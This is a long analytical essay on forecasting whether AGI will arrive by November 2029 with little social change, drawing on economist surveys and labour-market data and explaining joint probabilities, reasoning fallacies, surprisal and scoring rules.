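The median economist's forecast for the rapid scenario would narrowly count as little change under the thresholds in the six questions for November 2029. Growth of 3.3% is below the 5% threshold, and unemployment of 6% is below the 8% threshold. For participation, the survey covered everyone aged 16 and over, whereas the fifth question covers people aged 25 to 54. Economists expect 61.5% participation in 2030 if progress is slow and 59.1% if it is rapid. If the rate for people aged 25 to 54 differed by the same proportion, it would fall from about 83.5% to just above the 80% threshold.

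The medians don't show how much doubt there was. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' answers for the rapid scenario and found a 10% to 25% chance that growth would average more than 5% in 2025–2029. The third question uses a single year, which can differ more from the trend than a five-year average can.

In the survey, the public's median forecast for the rapid scenario was growth of 3.5% and participation of 60.6% in 2030, so ordinary people didn't predict an upheaval either. An outcome near these medians would seem surprisingly small only to people who expected far more, such as those who have discussed growth of around 30% a year.

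The survey's web page displayed past data prominently, which may have pulled people's answers towards the historical trend and made these forecasts too cautious. The growth forecast for 2030 is an average over 2025–2029, but in the rapid scenario AI doesn't have to reach the described level until the end of 2030, so much of that average would come from years before such AI existed. This makes the figure a suitable comparison for Altman's forecast, which also has a deadline soon after AGI would arrive, but weak evidence about how AGI affects an economy once people have had time to use it.

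The changes forecast for 2050 are much larger. Annual labor force participation was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had jobs, and the richest tenth last held 80% of wealth in 1939. The economists' pooled answers also give about a one in seven chance that rapid progress would push participation below 45%.

*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports forecasts by LEAP's expert panel. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow 5% a year in 2050, up from about 2% now. But the panel expects average life satisfaction worldwide, on a scale from 0 to 10, to rise only from 5.44 to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, almost regardless of how fast AI improves. This second forecast is weak support for Altman's social claim, because average life satisfaction could stay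 flat through enormous changes. Neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the COVID-19 pandemic moved the world average much.

### As important as electricity by 2040?

Forecasts for 2040 allow for much more social change. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's experts gave AI an average 35% chance of reaching level 8 on the Technological Richter Scale, the level of electricity, by then. They gave 24% to level 9, the level of agriculture, 11% to level 10, and the remaining 30% to level 7 or below. Superforecasters gave almost identical answers.

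Experts and superforecasters had both raised their estimates since the summer of 2025. Among people who answered both times, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. In 2025 superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" as the most likely outcome, but by 2026 they most often chose "technology of the century".

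Forecasts moved less uniformly than the averages suggest. Among repeat participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. On average, the panel still put most of its probability on a very large effect within about a decade of Altman's deadline. Altman also expects great change in the long term, so he could agree with the panel about 2040 and still expect little change by 2029.

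### Many firms use AI, but few rely on it

Surveys of AI use at work differ widely. According to Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening*, US Census Bureau data from late 2025 implied that 11% of workers, weighted by employment, were using AI to produce goods and services. In another survey, 37% of Americans used generative AI at work in September 2025, down from 46% in June. The Census Bureau asks managers a narrowly worded question about production, while other surveys ask employees whether they use AI at all.

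The trend within one survey is more informative than a comparison between surveys. Goldman Sachs surveys alumni of its training programme for small businesses. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that the share using AI rose from 56% in 2024 to 77% in 2025 and 86% in August 2026. Only 15% had fully built it into their main operations. Of the owners who used AI, 84% said it had not changed the size of their workforce, 6% said they had cut staff because of it, and 5% said they had added some. Owners who sign up for a business course are probably keener on new tools than most, so 86% is probably too high for small businesses in general.

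Larger surveys find equally small effects. The National Bureau of Economic Research surveyed executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries, as described in @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026). Of these firms, 69% used AI, but over 90% said it had not affected employment between 2023 and 2025. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. They expected AI to cut jobs by 0.7% over the following three years, while American employees who answered the same question expected it to add 0.5%.

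Adoption so far fits Altman's social claim, because most firms have adopted AI without reorganising around it. The surveys ask about AI directly, so AI is clearly the cause of the effects they record, but executives can report only the effects they notice.

### Revenue and productivity

AI companies' revenue grew far faster in 2025 than forecasters expected. Mint put all AI revenue at about $50 billion a year, and cited a JPMorgan Chase estimate that the industry needs around $650 billion a year to justify its planned spending on data centres.

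US GDP is about $30 trillion, so $50 billion is still less than 0.2% of it, and even three times as much would be 0.5%. But revenue measures what customers pay, and they may benefit by much more. LEAP's experts guess that the average American chatbot user would want about $450 to give up AI for a month, many times the price of an ordinary subscription. GDP wouldn't include the benefit beyond the subscription price.

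AI's effects might show up first in productivity. US output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). But quarterly figures vary a lot, and the gain over the year to that quarter was 2.1%. The longer comparison is more consistent with an effect from AI, since productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

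AI is unlikely to explain most of that improvement, because the faster period began almost three years before ChatGPT came out. Productivity growth has also slowed while AI use has spread, from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025, according to revised figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026). The executives in the four-country survey estimated that AI had raised sales per employee by 0.29% over three years, or about 0.1% a year, compared with an improvement of 0.7 percentage points a year since 2019.

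Spending on AI may have contributed more to productivity growth than using it. The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* (2026), a Reuters report, says a boom in AI spending probably fuelled the fast productivity growth of late 2025. It also describes the expansion as "jobless", since the economy added only 584,000 jobs in 2025, compared with 2 million in 2024. Economists blamed the government's trade and immigration policies, which reduced both the demand for workers and the supply. Firms investing heavily in AI were also unsure how many workers they would need.

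Workers received 53.0% of economic output in the third quarter of 2026, the smallest share since the series began in 1947. The economists in Karger's survey expected labour's share to fall, and to fall further the faster AI improved. But the share has been drifting down for more than two decades, so a record low is not in itself evidence of AI's influence. None of the six questions covers labour's share, so society could pass all four of their tests for little change while income moved steadily from workers to owners.

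### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence that AI has already reduced employment concerns young workers. As Karger and colleagues report, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to other workers since generative AI spread. Older workers in the same occupations saw little effect. Employers may be keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners.

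*New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* (PYMNTS, 2026) found that small businesses were about four times as likely to say they had skipped a hire because of AI as to say they had laid someone off because of it. Skipped hires don't appear in layoff statistics, and they mostly hurt people looking for a first job.

Other studies make it doubtful that AI caused the whole decline. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it wasn't linked to whether a young person's employer had adopted AI. AI might still have contributed, because a firm that hasn't adopted it might stop hiring juniors if it expects to adopt it soon. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman is now "pretty sure" AI is net job-creating* describes research from several universities that dates the slump among programmers and copywriters to early 2022, months before ChatGPT. ChatGPT therefore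 can't have started that slump, although it may have prolonged it.

The wider labour market shows little sign of AI's effects. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely* (2026) reports that the Yale Budget Lab, which has tracked these effects since ChatGPT's release, found no meaningful change through March 2026 in the mix of occupations or in how long people from jobs exposed to AI stay unemployed. Thubron's *Sam Altman is "delighted" his AI jobs apocalypse prediction was wrong* reports that technology companies had announced more than 115,000 layoffs in 2026 by late May, nearly as many as in all of 2025. But American employers lay off or discharge about 1.6 million people in an ordinary month.

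Companies' own explanations for layoffs are unreliable evidence of how many jobs AI has replaced. In February 2026, Altman said that some firms engage in "AI washing", blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway, but he added that AI was also displacing some people (Fortune, 2026). Investors may forgive layoffs more readily when they look like progress, which would give companies a reason to blame AI. A forecaster should therefore count a job as lost to AI only if there is evidence that AI now does the work.

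### Public opinion has moved further

Americans' expectations of AI have changed more than their economy has. In March 2026, a Quinnipiac poll found that 70% thought AI would reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won’t happen* (2026) adds that 30% were worried about their own jobs. The Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026) describes a growing backlash against the industry and its data centres.

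This worry hasn't made AI a leading political issue, at least by the Gallup measure in the sixth question, which was below 1% at the end of 2025. People can tell a pollster that AI threatens jobs and still care more about prices or immigration.

People are concerned about AI, but its effects on their lives may not be the main cause. Altman said in August that AI leaders had frightened the public with talk of destroying the world and eliminating half of all jobs. If he is right, public concern reflects what people have heard about AI at least as much as their own experience of it.

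Politics could still change quickly once job losses became obvious. In Karger's survey, 57% of the public supported a guaranteed government job for anyone who wants one, compared with 14% of economists. Respondents thought Congress was unlikely to pass any of the survey's six policies by the end of 2026, and the median economist gave a universal basic income less than a 1% chance. Many expected rapid AI progress to make such laws more likely in the long run.

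### Altman grades his own predictions

At a Commonwealth Bank of Australia event on 26 May 2026, Altman said his company, OpenAI, had predicted the technology more or less correctly but had been "pretty wrong" about its effects on society and the economy. He had expected AI to do far more damage to entry-level white-collar jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong", according to the bank's report, *‘We try to think out loud’* (2026).

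Altman was grading an earlier expectation that AI would disrupt work quickly, so the quotation does not show that he had given up his opposite social forecast from November 2024. Capacity, a trade publication, links the predictions he graded to 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. *Sam Altman Says AI 'Jobs Apocalypse' He Once Predicted Probably Won't Happen* (Schneid, 2026), an article in Time, lists some of his old claims, including that AI would "probably replace most of the jobs people do today".

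On a podcast released on 23 August, Altman said he had thought that soon after GPT-4, in 2023, there would be much more disruption, "with the software business up for grabs right away". In Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*, he attributes his mistake to inertia, because people keep doing the same things, buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. He also called society's inertia "probably a good feature".

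So Altman's error was to expect too much change, and correcting it leads towards the November 2024 forecast. But the lack of much change so far doesn't confirm that forecast, because it would also be likely if AGI were still far away. Altman said in May that companies' adoption of AI was "still very early", so by his own account most of the evidence that could test the forecast is yet to come.

Altman's predictions have also varied. Fortune (2026) reports that he warned in June 2025 that entry-level jobs were at serious risk, seven months after he had predicted surprisingly little change. A forecaster who publicly predicts both upheaval and calm can claim success whatever happens. Grading the November 2024 statement on its own avoids this problem, because Altman's score then doesn't depend on whether his later remarks agree with it.

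Altman has since gone further and said he is "pretty sure" that AI has so far created more jobs than it has destroyed. The Decoder notes that no study has found a significant effect on the labour market as a whole, so there is as little evidence for a net gain in jobs as for a net loss. A remark he made in May is more useful because it includes a date and can be checked in May 2027. Asked why AI wasn't yet raising companies' productivity and revenue, he said it would take a little longer, but that he would be "more concerned" if people were still asking in a year.

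### Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs

Dario Amodei's best-known forecast is almost the opposite of Altman's. In 2025 he said that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and push unemployment to 10% to 20%. His deadline falls in 2030, a few months after Altman's. Because he said "could", the forecast is hard to prove wrong, but its numbers make it far more specific than Altman's "surprisingly little".

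If half of these jobs disappeared at a steady rate over five years, 15% of all entry-level white-collar jobs would be gone after a year and a half. None of the studies shows a loss that broad. The 13% decline that Brynjolfsson and his co-authors measured applies only to the most exposed occupations, and much of it came before Amodei spoke. Job losses needn't be steady, though, and someone who expects AI to improve rapidly would expect most of them near the end of the five years.

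Economists consider his unemployment figures very unlikely. Their median forecast for 2030 is 5%, and the pooled forecasts have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. If the forecasts followed a bell curve, unemployment would have about a 12% chance of exceeding 8% and about a 2% chance of exceeding 10%. Unemployment rises further in bad times than it falls in good ones, so the true distribution is probably skewed toward high unemployment and both chances are somewhat higher.

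Reports disagree about whether Amodei still holds this view. In May 2026, Fortune wrote that he now thinks automation may expand the work people do. In the same week, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah repeated Amodei's warnings about the dangers of AI at a Vatican conference. Either way, Amodei's 2025 forecast should be graded as he made it. If unemployment reaches 10% by November 2029, the fourth question resolves to yes and Altman's social claim fails. If it is still near 5%, Amodei's forecast will have only a few months left to come true.

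## Combine the two estimates into one forecast

The combined forecast is the chance of AGI multiplied by the chance of little social change given AGI. The second number depends on when AGI arrives and what kind of AGI it is. The inputs below are all illustrative. The chances of AGI are the best estimates reached above, 25% for the strict definition and 70% for the loose one. The monthly rates of social change are assumptions that no one has measured, so readers may want to try their own.

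### Four possible outcomes

"Little change" again means that the answers to questions 3 to 6 are all no in November 2029. For the strict definition, the calculation uses three inputs:

- AGI has a 25% chance of arriving in the 36 months to the end of November 2029. If it does arrive in that time, every month is equally likely.
- In each month after it arrives, AGI has a 3% chance of pushing society over at least one of the four thresholds. Once over, society stays over.
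- Something other than AGI, such as a recession, has a 15% chance of putting society over a threshold at the deadline. This is in line with the earlier estimate of somewhat less than 19%.

If AGI arrives one year before the deadline, the chance that it pushes society over no threshold is 0.97¹², or 69%. If it arrives three years before, the chance is 0.97³⁶, or 33%. The average over all arrival dates is

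(1 − 0.97³⁶) / (36 × 0.0305) ≈ 61%

where 0.0305 is the continuous equivalent of 3% a month (minus the natural logarithm of 0.97). Society also has to avoid the other shocks, so the chance of little change given AGI is 0.61 × 0.85, or 52%. The chance of AGI and little change is 0.25 × 0.52, or 13%.

| | Little change | Large change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 13% | 12% | 25% |
| No AGI | 64% | 11% | 75% |
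| Total | 77% | 23% | 100% |

Altman is right only in the top left cell. In the cell below it, society has changed just as little by 2029, but he is wrong because AGI hasn't arrived. Someone who judged him only by how little society had changed would call him right in 77% of futures, about six times as often as he would actually be right.

The 52% is fairly close to what economists expect. Their median forecast for rapid AI progress put labour force participation just above the threshold in question 5, so participation alone had a nearly even chance of falling below it. Because any of the other three thresholds could also be crossed, their forecasts imply a somewhat less than 50% chance of little change.

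### The deadline does much of the work

At the same 3% monthly rate, the chance that AGI has not pushed society over any threshold five years after it arrives is 0.97⁶⁰, or 16%. The chance by November 2029 is 61%, even though AGI is equally powerful in both calculations, because AGI that arrives within the window has had an average of only 18 months to change anything by then.

| AGI arrives | Chance that it crosses no threshold by November 2029 | Share of all such futures |
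|---|---|---|
| December 2026 to November 2027 | 40% | 22% |
| December 2027 to November 2028 | 58% | 32% |
| December 2028 to November 2029 | 84% | 46% |

So in nearly half of the futures in which Altman is right, AGI arrives less than a year before the deadline. The judges would have to mark his forecast correct even if unemployment doubled in 2031.

Strict AGI is also more likely to arrive late in the window than early, because today's systems still fall far short of it. If half of the arrivals fell in the last year, 30% in the middle year and 20% in the first, the 61% would become 67% and the joint forecast would become 14%.

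Altman said at DealBook that a lot may change after the first couple of years, which makes the deadline matter even more. Suppose AGI has no chance of pushing society over a threshold for 24 months and a 6% chance in every month after that. Society then has a 90% chance of crossing no threshold by November 2029, but only an 11% chance of crossing none within five years of AGI's arrival. Someone who believes this should be confident that society will change little by the deadline and also expect an upheaval soon after it.

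A forecaster can avoid the problem by also giving a probability of little change five years after AGI arrives, whenever that is. Two people who both give a 60% chance of little change by November 2029 may give 16% and 60% for the five years after AGI, and readers can then tell which of them expects AGI to matter little.

### Strict and loose AGI give different answers

Loose AGI may not be able to replace many workers, so a lower monthly rate is more appropriate. The next table uses 1% and keeps the 15% for other shocks.

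| | Strict AGI | Loose AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by November 2029 | 25% | 70% |
| Monthly chance that AGI crosses a threshold | 3% | 1% |
| Chance of little change given AGI | 52% | 71% |
| **AGI and little change** | **13%** | **50%** |
| AGI and large change | 12% | 20% |
| No AGI and little change | 64% | 26% |
| No AGI and large change | 11% | 5% |

(The loose column adds up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.)

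One person could therefore give Altman's forecast a 13% chance and another 50%, although they agreed about everything except the meaning of AGI.

On a still looser definition, AGI is already here. OpenAI's Greg Brockman announced its arrival at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*), though Business Standard notes that the company did not formally make the claim in its launch materials. Days earlier, its chief executive, Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term". If AGI did arrive on 3 September, its probability is 100% and it will have had 39 months to change society by the deadline. With a 1% monthly rate and the same allowance for other shocks, the forecast has a 57% chance of coming true.

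Anyone who counts Astra as AGI should also base their estimate of social change on a system with Astra's abilities. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate multi-step work. It would be no surprise if a system that falls short on so much office work left employment much as it was.

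If a forecaster changes her definition of AGI halfway, the resulting number is not a valid forecast under either definition. For example, if she starts with the 70% chance of loose AGI but estimates the effects of strict AGI, she gets 0.70 × 0.52, or 36%.

### The two halves are not independent

Karger and colleagues describe forecasts of AI's economic effects as "unavoidably, joint forecasts" about what AI can do and how it spreads through the economy. A forecaster who treats the two as independent multiplies the 25% chance of AGI by the overall chance of little change, which is 77% in the strict example. The result is 19% instead of the correct 13%, because the 77% includes futures without AGI, where little change is more likely.

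A model published by Anthropic illustrates how strongly the social half of the forecast can depend on capability. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) modelled how three paths of AI progress would affect the American economy by 2030. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. On the extreme path, it does almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy grows by 15% a year, three times the threshold in question 3. These are scenarios rather than predictions, and another model could produce smaller effects from the same capabilities. But a forecaster whose estimate of AGI moves from the modest path to the extreme one also needs to revise her estimate of social change.

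There is a simple check for this error. The overall chance of little change has to equal the average of the chances with and without AGI, weighted by how likely each is:

P(little change) = P(AGI) × P(little change, given AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(little change, given no AGI)

In the strict example, this is 0.25 × 0.52 + 0.75 × 0.85, or 77%. If the forecaster instinctively gives little change a 90% chance overall, she has to revise something, because even if AGI were certain to change nothing, the total would be only 85%.

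In a study by Karger and colleagues, between 11% and 21% of economists, depending on the question, failed a similar check. The team fitted one curve to each economist's forecast for the economy overall and another to their forecast given rapid AI progress. In the failing cases, the two curves were incompatible because the overall range was too narrow for both the chance the economist gave to rapid progress and the wide range of outcomes they expected from it. Some of these failures may come from the shape of the curves rather than the economists' beliefs, although the team had already checked the answers for inconsistencies and invited people to correct them.

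### A good story can seem more likely than its parts

People can judge two events together more likely than one of them alone when the pair makes a good story. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) showed this with 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a 1982 forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

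Each group saw only one of the two statements. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* therefore rejects the objection that the first group took the question to mean a suspension without an invasion, since that group had no reason to think of an invasion.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than how likely the cause and effect are together. The conditional estimate is higher, and it pulls up their estimate of the two together. Altman's forecast invites the same mistake. He gives a cause (people adapt quickly) and a familiar example (the Turing test), which make it easy to picture AGI arriving and everyone carrying on as usual. The ease of picturing this is at best a guide to the 52% chance of little change once AGI exists, not to the 13% chance of both AGI within five years and little change.

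Tversky and Kahneman also found ways to reduce the error. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of these students, 65% gave the second group a higher figure, although everyone in it also belongs to the first. The share making the error fell to 31% when students also had to estimate how many men were over 55, to 25% when they estimated numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% with both changes. These questions were easy, and the methods that Tversky and Kahneman tried on a harder problem, such as offering a bet, worked less well. Still, a forecaster can easily imagine 100 futures, count 25 with strict AGI, and then count the 13 of those in which little has changed.

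### Too many steps can make anything look unlikely

Splitting a forecast into parts can also make its probability much too low. *The multiple stage fallacy* uses an example from Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six things that Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies to less than 2%. After Trump had passed the first four stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets gave 74%. The essay accepts that a low starting probability might have been reasonable, but argues that the probability for each step must assume the earlier steps have already happened. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than expected, so his chance of surviving the fifth should rise.

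It is easy to make the same mistake with the four social thresholds. Suppose that, given AGI, society has an 80% chance of staying within each one. The chance of staying within all four would be only 41% if they were independent, and 80% if they always moved together. The actual chance is somewhere in between, because if AGI has barely affected unemployment, fewer people are likely to call AI the country's biggest problem. The calculation above avoids this mistake by using one monthly rate for all four thresholds.

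However, compounding a monthly rate can overstate the chance of social change. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how, when an event can happen in any of several ways, many small chances can add up to a total that is too high. Here, each month gives AGI another chance to change society. Compounding a steady 3% assumes that the months are independent and that the forecaster knows the rate, when she may have no idea whether society is robust or fragile. If she thinks 1% and 5% a month are equally likely, her average is still 3%, but the chance that AGI has crossed no threshold after five years is 30% instead of 16%. Within the window, the difference is much smaller, 65% instead of 61%.

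### A median is not a prediction

Metaculus's median date for its harder AGI question is October 2032, but that still implies about a 31% chance of AGI by November 2029. Social forecasts are just as easy to misread. The median economist expects growth of 3.3% a year if AI progresses rapidly, which is below the threshold in question 3. But when economists gave a growth rate that they thought had only a 10% chance of being exceeded, the median answer was 5.5%.

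Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use AGI forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, not as single figures to optimise around. In the strict example, the most likely outcome by far is no AGI and little change. A government that planned only for that would be unprepared for AGI with large social change, which has a 12% chance.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time in the strict calculation, which starts at 13%. The range for the chance of AGI comes from the earlier estimate, and the other ranges are illustrative.

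| Input | Range | Joint forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI | 15% to 35% | 8% to 18% |
| Monthly chance that AGI crosses a threshold | 6% to 1% | 9% to 18% |
| Arrival, given that AGI comes | all in the first year to all in the last | 9% to 18% |
| Chance of other shocks | 20% to 10% | 12% to 14% |

Changing the definition of AGI moves the answer from 13% to 50%, more than any of these changes does. A forecaster should therefore start by deciding what she means by AGI.

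Once she has settled that, the chance of AGI and the monthly rate matter about equally, the first because it has a larger effect on the forecast and the second because it is more uncertain. The joint forecast is proportional to the chance of AGI, so doubling that chance doubles the forecast. Doubling the monthly rate from 3% to 6% reduces the forecast by only about a third, because in many scenarios AGI arrives too late for the rate to make much difference. But forecasters know far less about the monthly rate, because no society has yet had AGI to react to, whereas surveys, markets and measured trends provide evidence about the chance of AGI.

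Varying both the chance of AGI and the monthly rate widens the range. Under the strict definition, a 15% chance of AGI and a monthly rate of 6% give a joint forecast of 5%, while a 35% chance and a monthly rate of 1% give 25%. Under the loose definition, the earlier range of 55% to 80% and monthly rates from 2% down to 0.5% give 33% to 62%. Even with generous assumptions, the forecast for strict AGI stays below the range for loose AGI.

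### What an 80% believer has to think

Altman gave no probability, but suppose someone repeats his forecast and says she is 80% sure of it. She must then give each half a probability of at least 80%. If she gives one half exactly 80%, she must also be certain that the other half will come true if that one does.

The possibility of a recession or another shock makes her position even harder to defend. If causes other than AGI have a 15% chance of pushing society over a threshold, her forecast can't be more than 85% likely, even if AGI is certain to come and certain to change nothing. To reach 80%, she could be 97% sure that AGI will arrive by November 2029 and 97% sure that it won't push society over a threshold by then. The second figure requires a monthly rate of about 0.17%, less than a fifteenth of the rate in the strict example. At that rate, there would be a 90% chance that AGI still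 hadn't pushed society over a threshold five years after it arrived, so she can't agree with Altman that a lot may change after the first couple of years. If she instead assumes two quiet years and then a 6% monthly rate, her forecast is only 77% likely even if AGI is certain to arrive.

Her task is easier if she means only change caused by AGI, which is how the press paraphrased Altman. She then needs, for example, a 90% chance of AGI and a monthly rate of about 0.7%. These numbers are much less extreme, but 90% is still far above the 15% to 35% range for strict AGI. Under the loose definition, the best estimate that AGI arrives at all is 70%, which is already too low for her.

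Her last option is to say that AGI arrived with Astra. She then has to forecast only social change, using a monthly rate of about 0.6% if she counts change caused by AGI and about 0.16% if she counts change from any cause. Many people would accept this lower bar for AGI, but they would also expect less from such a system, so they would hardly be surprised if society changed little.

An 80% forecast can be right even if its parts sound overconfident. *Multiple stage fallacy*, another essay on Silver's mistake, notes that when markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the nomination in late March 2016, they must have implied something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of getting through the convention if he did. Those estimates may sound high, but he had already won many primaries. For strict AGI, comparable evidence would be a system that already outperformed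 professionals in most of the 30 test occupations and that companies had used widely for a year without much effect on jobs.

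## State surprise in numbers and update on it

If the November 2024 forecast comes true, someone who gave it a 13% chance should be more surprised than someone who gave it 80%. The difference depends only on the two probabilities, so both people can calculate it now, before either has a reason to bias the answer. They can use similar arithmetic to work out how much a new result in 2027 should change each person's probability.

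### Surprise in bits

The surprisal of an outcome grows as its probability shrinks:

surprisal = log₂(1/p)

Surprisal is measured in bits and depends on p, the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. An outcome with a 50% chance has a surprisal of one bit, and each halving of the probability adds another bit. *Examples of Surprisal*, a teaching page from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, compares surprisal to tossing coins that all land heads. Three heads in three tosses has a surprisal of three bits, and winning the lottery has about 24.

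In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. When it did, their surprisal was 5.4 bits, slightly more than for a fair coin landing heads five times in a row. Domain experts had given it 8.6%, so their surprisal was 3.5 bits. The table converts the probabilities that the Forecasting Research Institute published for all four AI results into bits.

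| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| MMLU score | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| QuALITY score | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Olympiad gold level | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Total (before rounding) | 15.0 | 9.0 |

Adding bits is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the totals are correct only if the four outcomes were independent. They weren't, so the superforecasters' combined surprise was between 5.4 and 15 bits.

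Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect some surprise. If she correctly gives an event a 2.3% chance, she has a 2.3% chance of 5.4 bits of surprise, when the event happens, and otherwise gets 0.03 bits. The average is 0.16 bits. Over a long record, her total surprise should be close to the sum of the averages for all her forecasts. If it is far higher, she has probably been overconfident.

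### Improbable but not surprising

In a lottery with a million tickets, whichever ticket wins has a surprisal of about 20 bits, yet nobody is astonished that some ticket won. The mathematician Warren Weaver distinguished rare events from surprising ones in 1948. According to *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* (2013), he held that a surprising event must be rare, but a rare event is surprising only if some other outcome was much more probable.

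Weaver's surprise index makes that comparison:

surprise index = (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²) / p

The numerator is the average probability we would expect the actual outcome to have, and p is the probability it had. Cook (2024), in *A surprising result about surprise index*, points out that the index is 1 whenever all outcomes are equally likely, however many there are. He contrasts this with the number of legs on a randomly chosen person, where two gives an index of about 1 and any other number gives a very high one, because two was so probable.

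If we count only two outcomes, gold level by 2025 or not, the olympiad result has an index of about 42 for the superforecasters and 10 for the domain experts. But the index depends on how the forecaster divides up the possibilities. If the superforecasters had spread their remaining 97.7% evenly over 30 later years and counted each year as a separate outcome, their index would be only 1.4, because no single year was much more likely than 2025. The two-way division is more useful here because people wanted to know whether AI would reach gold level so soon.

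The same problem affects surprisal. *Coincidences and the encounter problem* (2011), which compares Shannon's measure with Weaver's, quotes Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler as saying that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. A forecaster who wants to report her surprise in 2029 should therefore list the outcomes and their probabilities now.

### How scoring rules punish confident errors

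A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a grade. For a single yes-or-no question, the two best-known rules are

Brier score = (1 − p)²

logarithmic score = log₂(1/p)

where p is again the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better in both cases. The logarithmic score is simply the surprisal. I. J. Good, who also expected an ultraintelligent machine by about 1994, proposed it in 1952.

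| Probability of an event that then happened | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.010 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 1.0 |
| 8.6% (domain experts on the olympiad) | 0.835 | 3.5 |
| 2.3% (superforecasters on the olympiad) | 0.955 | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 10.0 |
| 0% | 1.000 | infinite |

On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score was 14% worse than the experts', but their logarithmic score was 54% worse. The Brier score can't exceed 1, so a forecaster who is already badly wrong loses little by being even more confident. The logarithmic score has no upper limit, which makes it better at exposing people who wrongly call things impossible. It can also be too harsh, because a single careless 0% for something that then happens gives an infinite penalty, which no number of good forecasts can offset.

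Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance but says 10% to sound decisive. She should expect a Brier score of 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1², or 0.25, which is worse than the 0.21 she would expect if she said 30%. If the score were just the distance between the forecast and the outcome, she would do best by saying 0%, and forecasters would often have a reason to exaggerate.

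Neither rule gives credit for a near miss on a date. Suppose two forecasters each gave a 10% chance to AGI arriving by 2029, and it does. The first had put 80% on 2030–2034 and 10% on later dates, and the second had put 10% and 80%. Both receive 3.3 bits, although the first was much closer. The ranked probability score (1969) instead adds up the squared errors in the running totals of the probabilities, so lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0.82 and the second 1.45.

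The difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores also shows how much one outcome should change our relative trust in them. If the November 2024 forecast comes true under the strict definition, someone who gave it 80% scores 0.3 bits and someone who gave it 13% scores 2.9 bits. An observer who had trusted them equally should favour the 80% forecaster by about 6 to 1. If the forecast fails, the observer should favour the 13% forecaster by about 4 to 1.

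### If you expect to revise upward, revise now

A coherent forecaster's probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, gives the principle's older names, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations. For a hypothesis H and a possible piece of evidence E,

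P(H) = P(E) × P(H, given E) + P(not E) × P(H, given not E)

Suppose a forecaster gives strict AGI by November 2029 a 25% chance and is waiting for a major test result. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a good result, which would raise her forecast to 40%. A poor result then has to lower it to about 19%, because 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 18.6% = 25%. If she says a poor result would leave her at 25%, the average forecast she expects to hold after the test is 29.5%. Either she should already be at 29.5%, or a good result is weaker evidence than she thinks.

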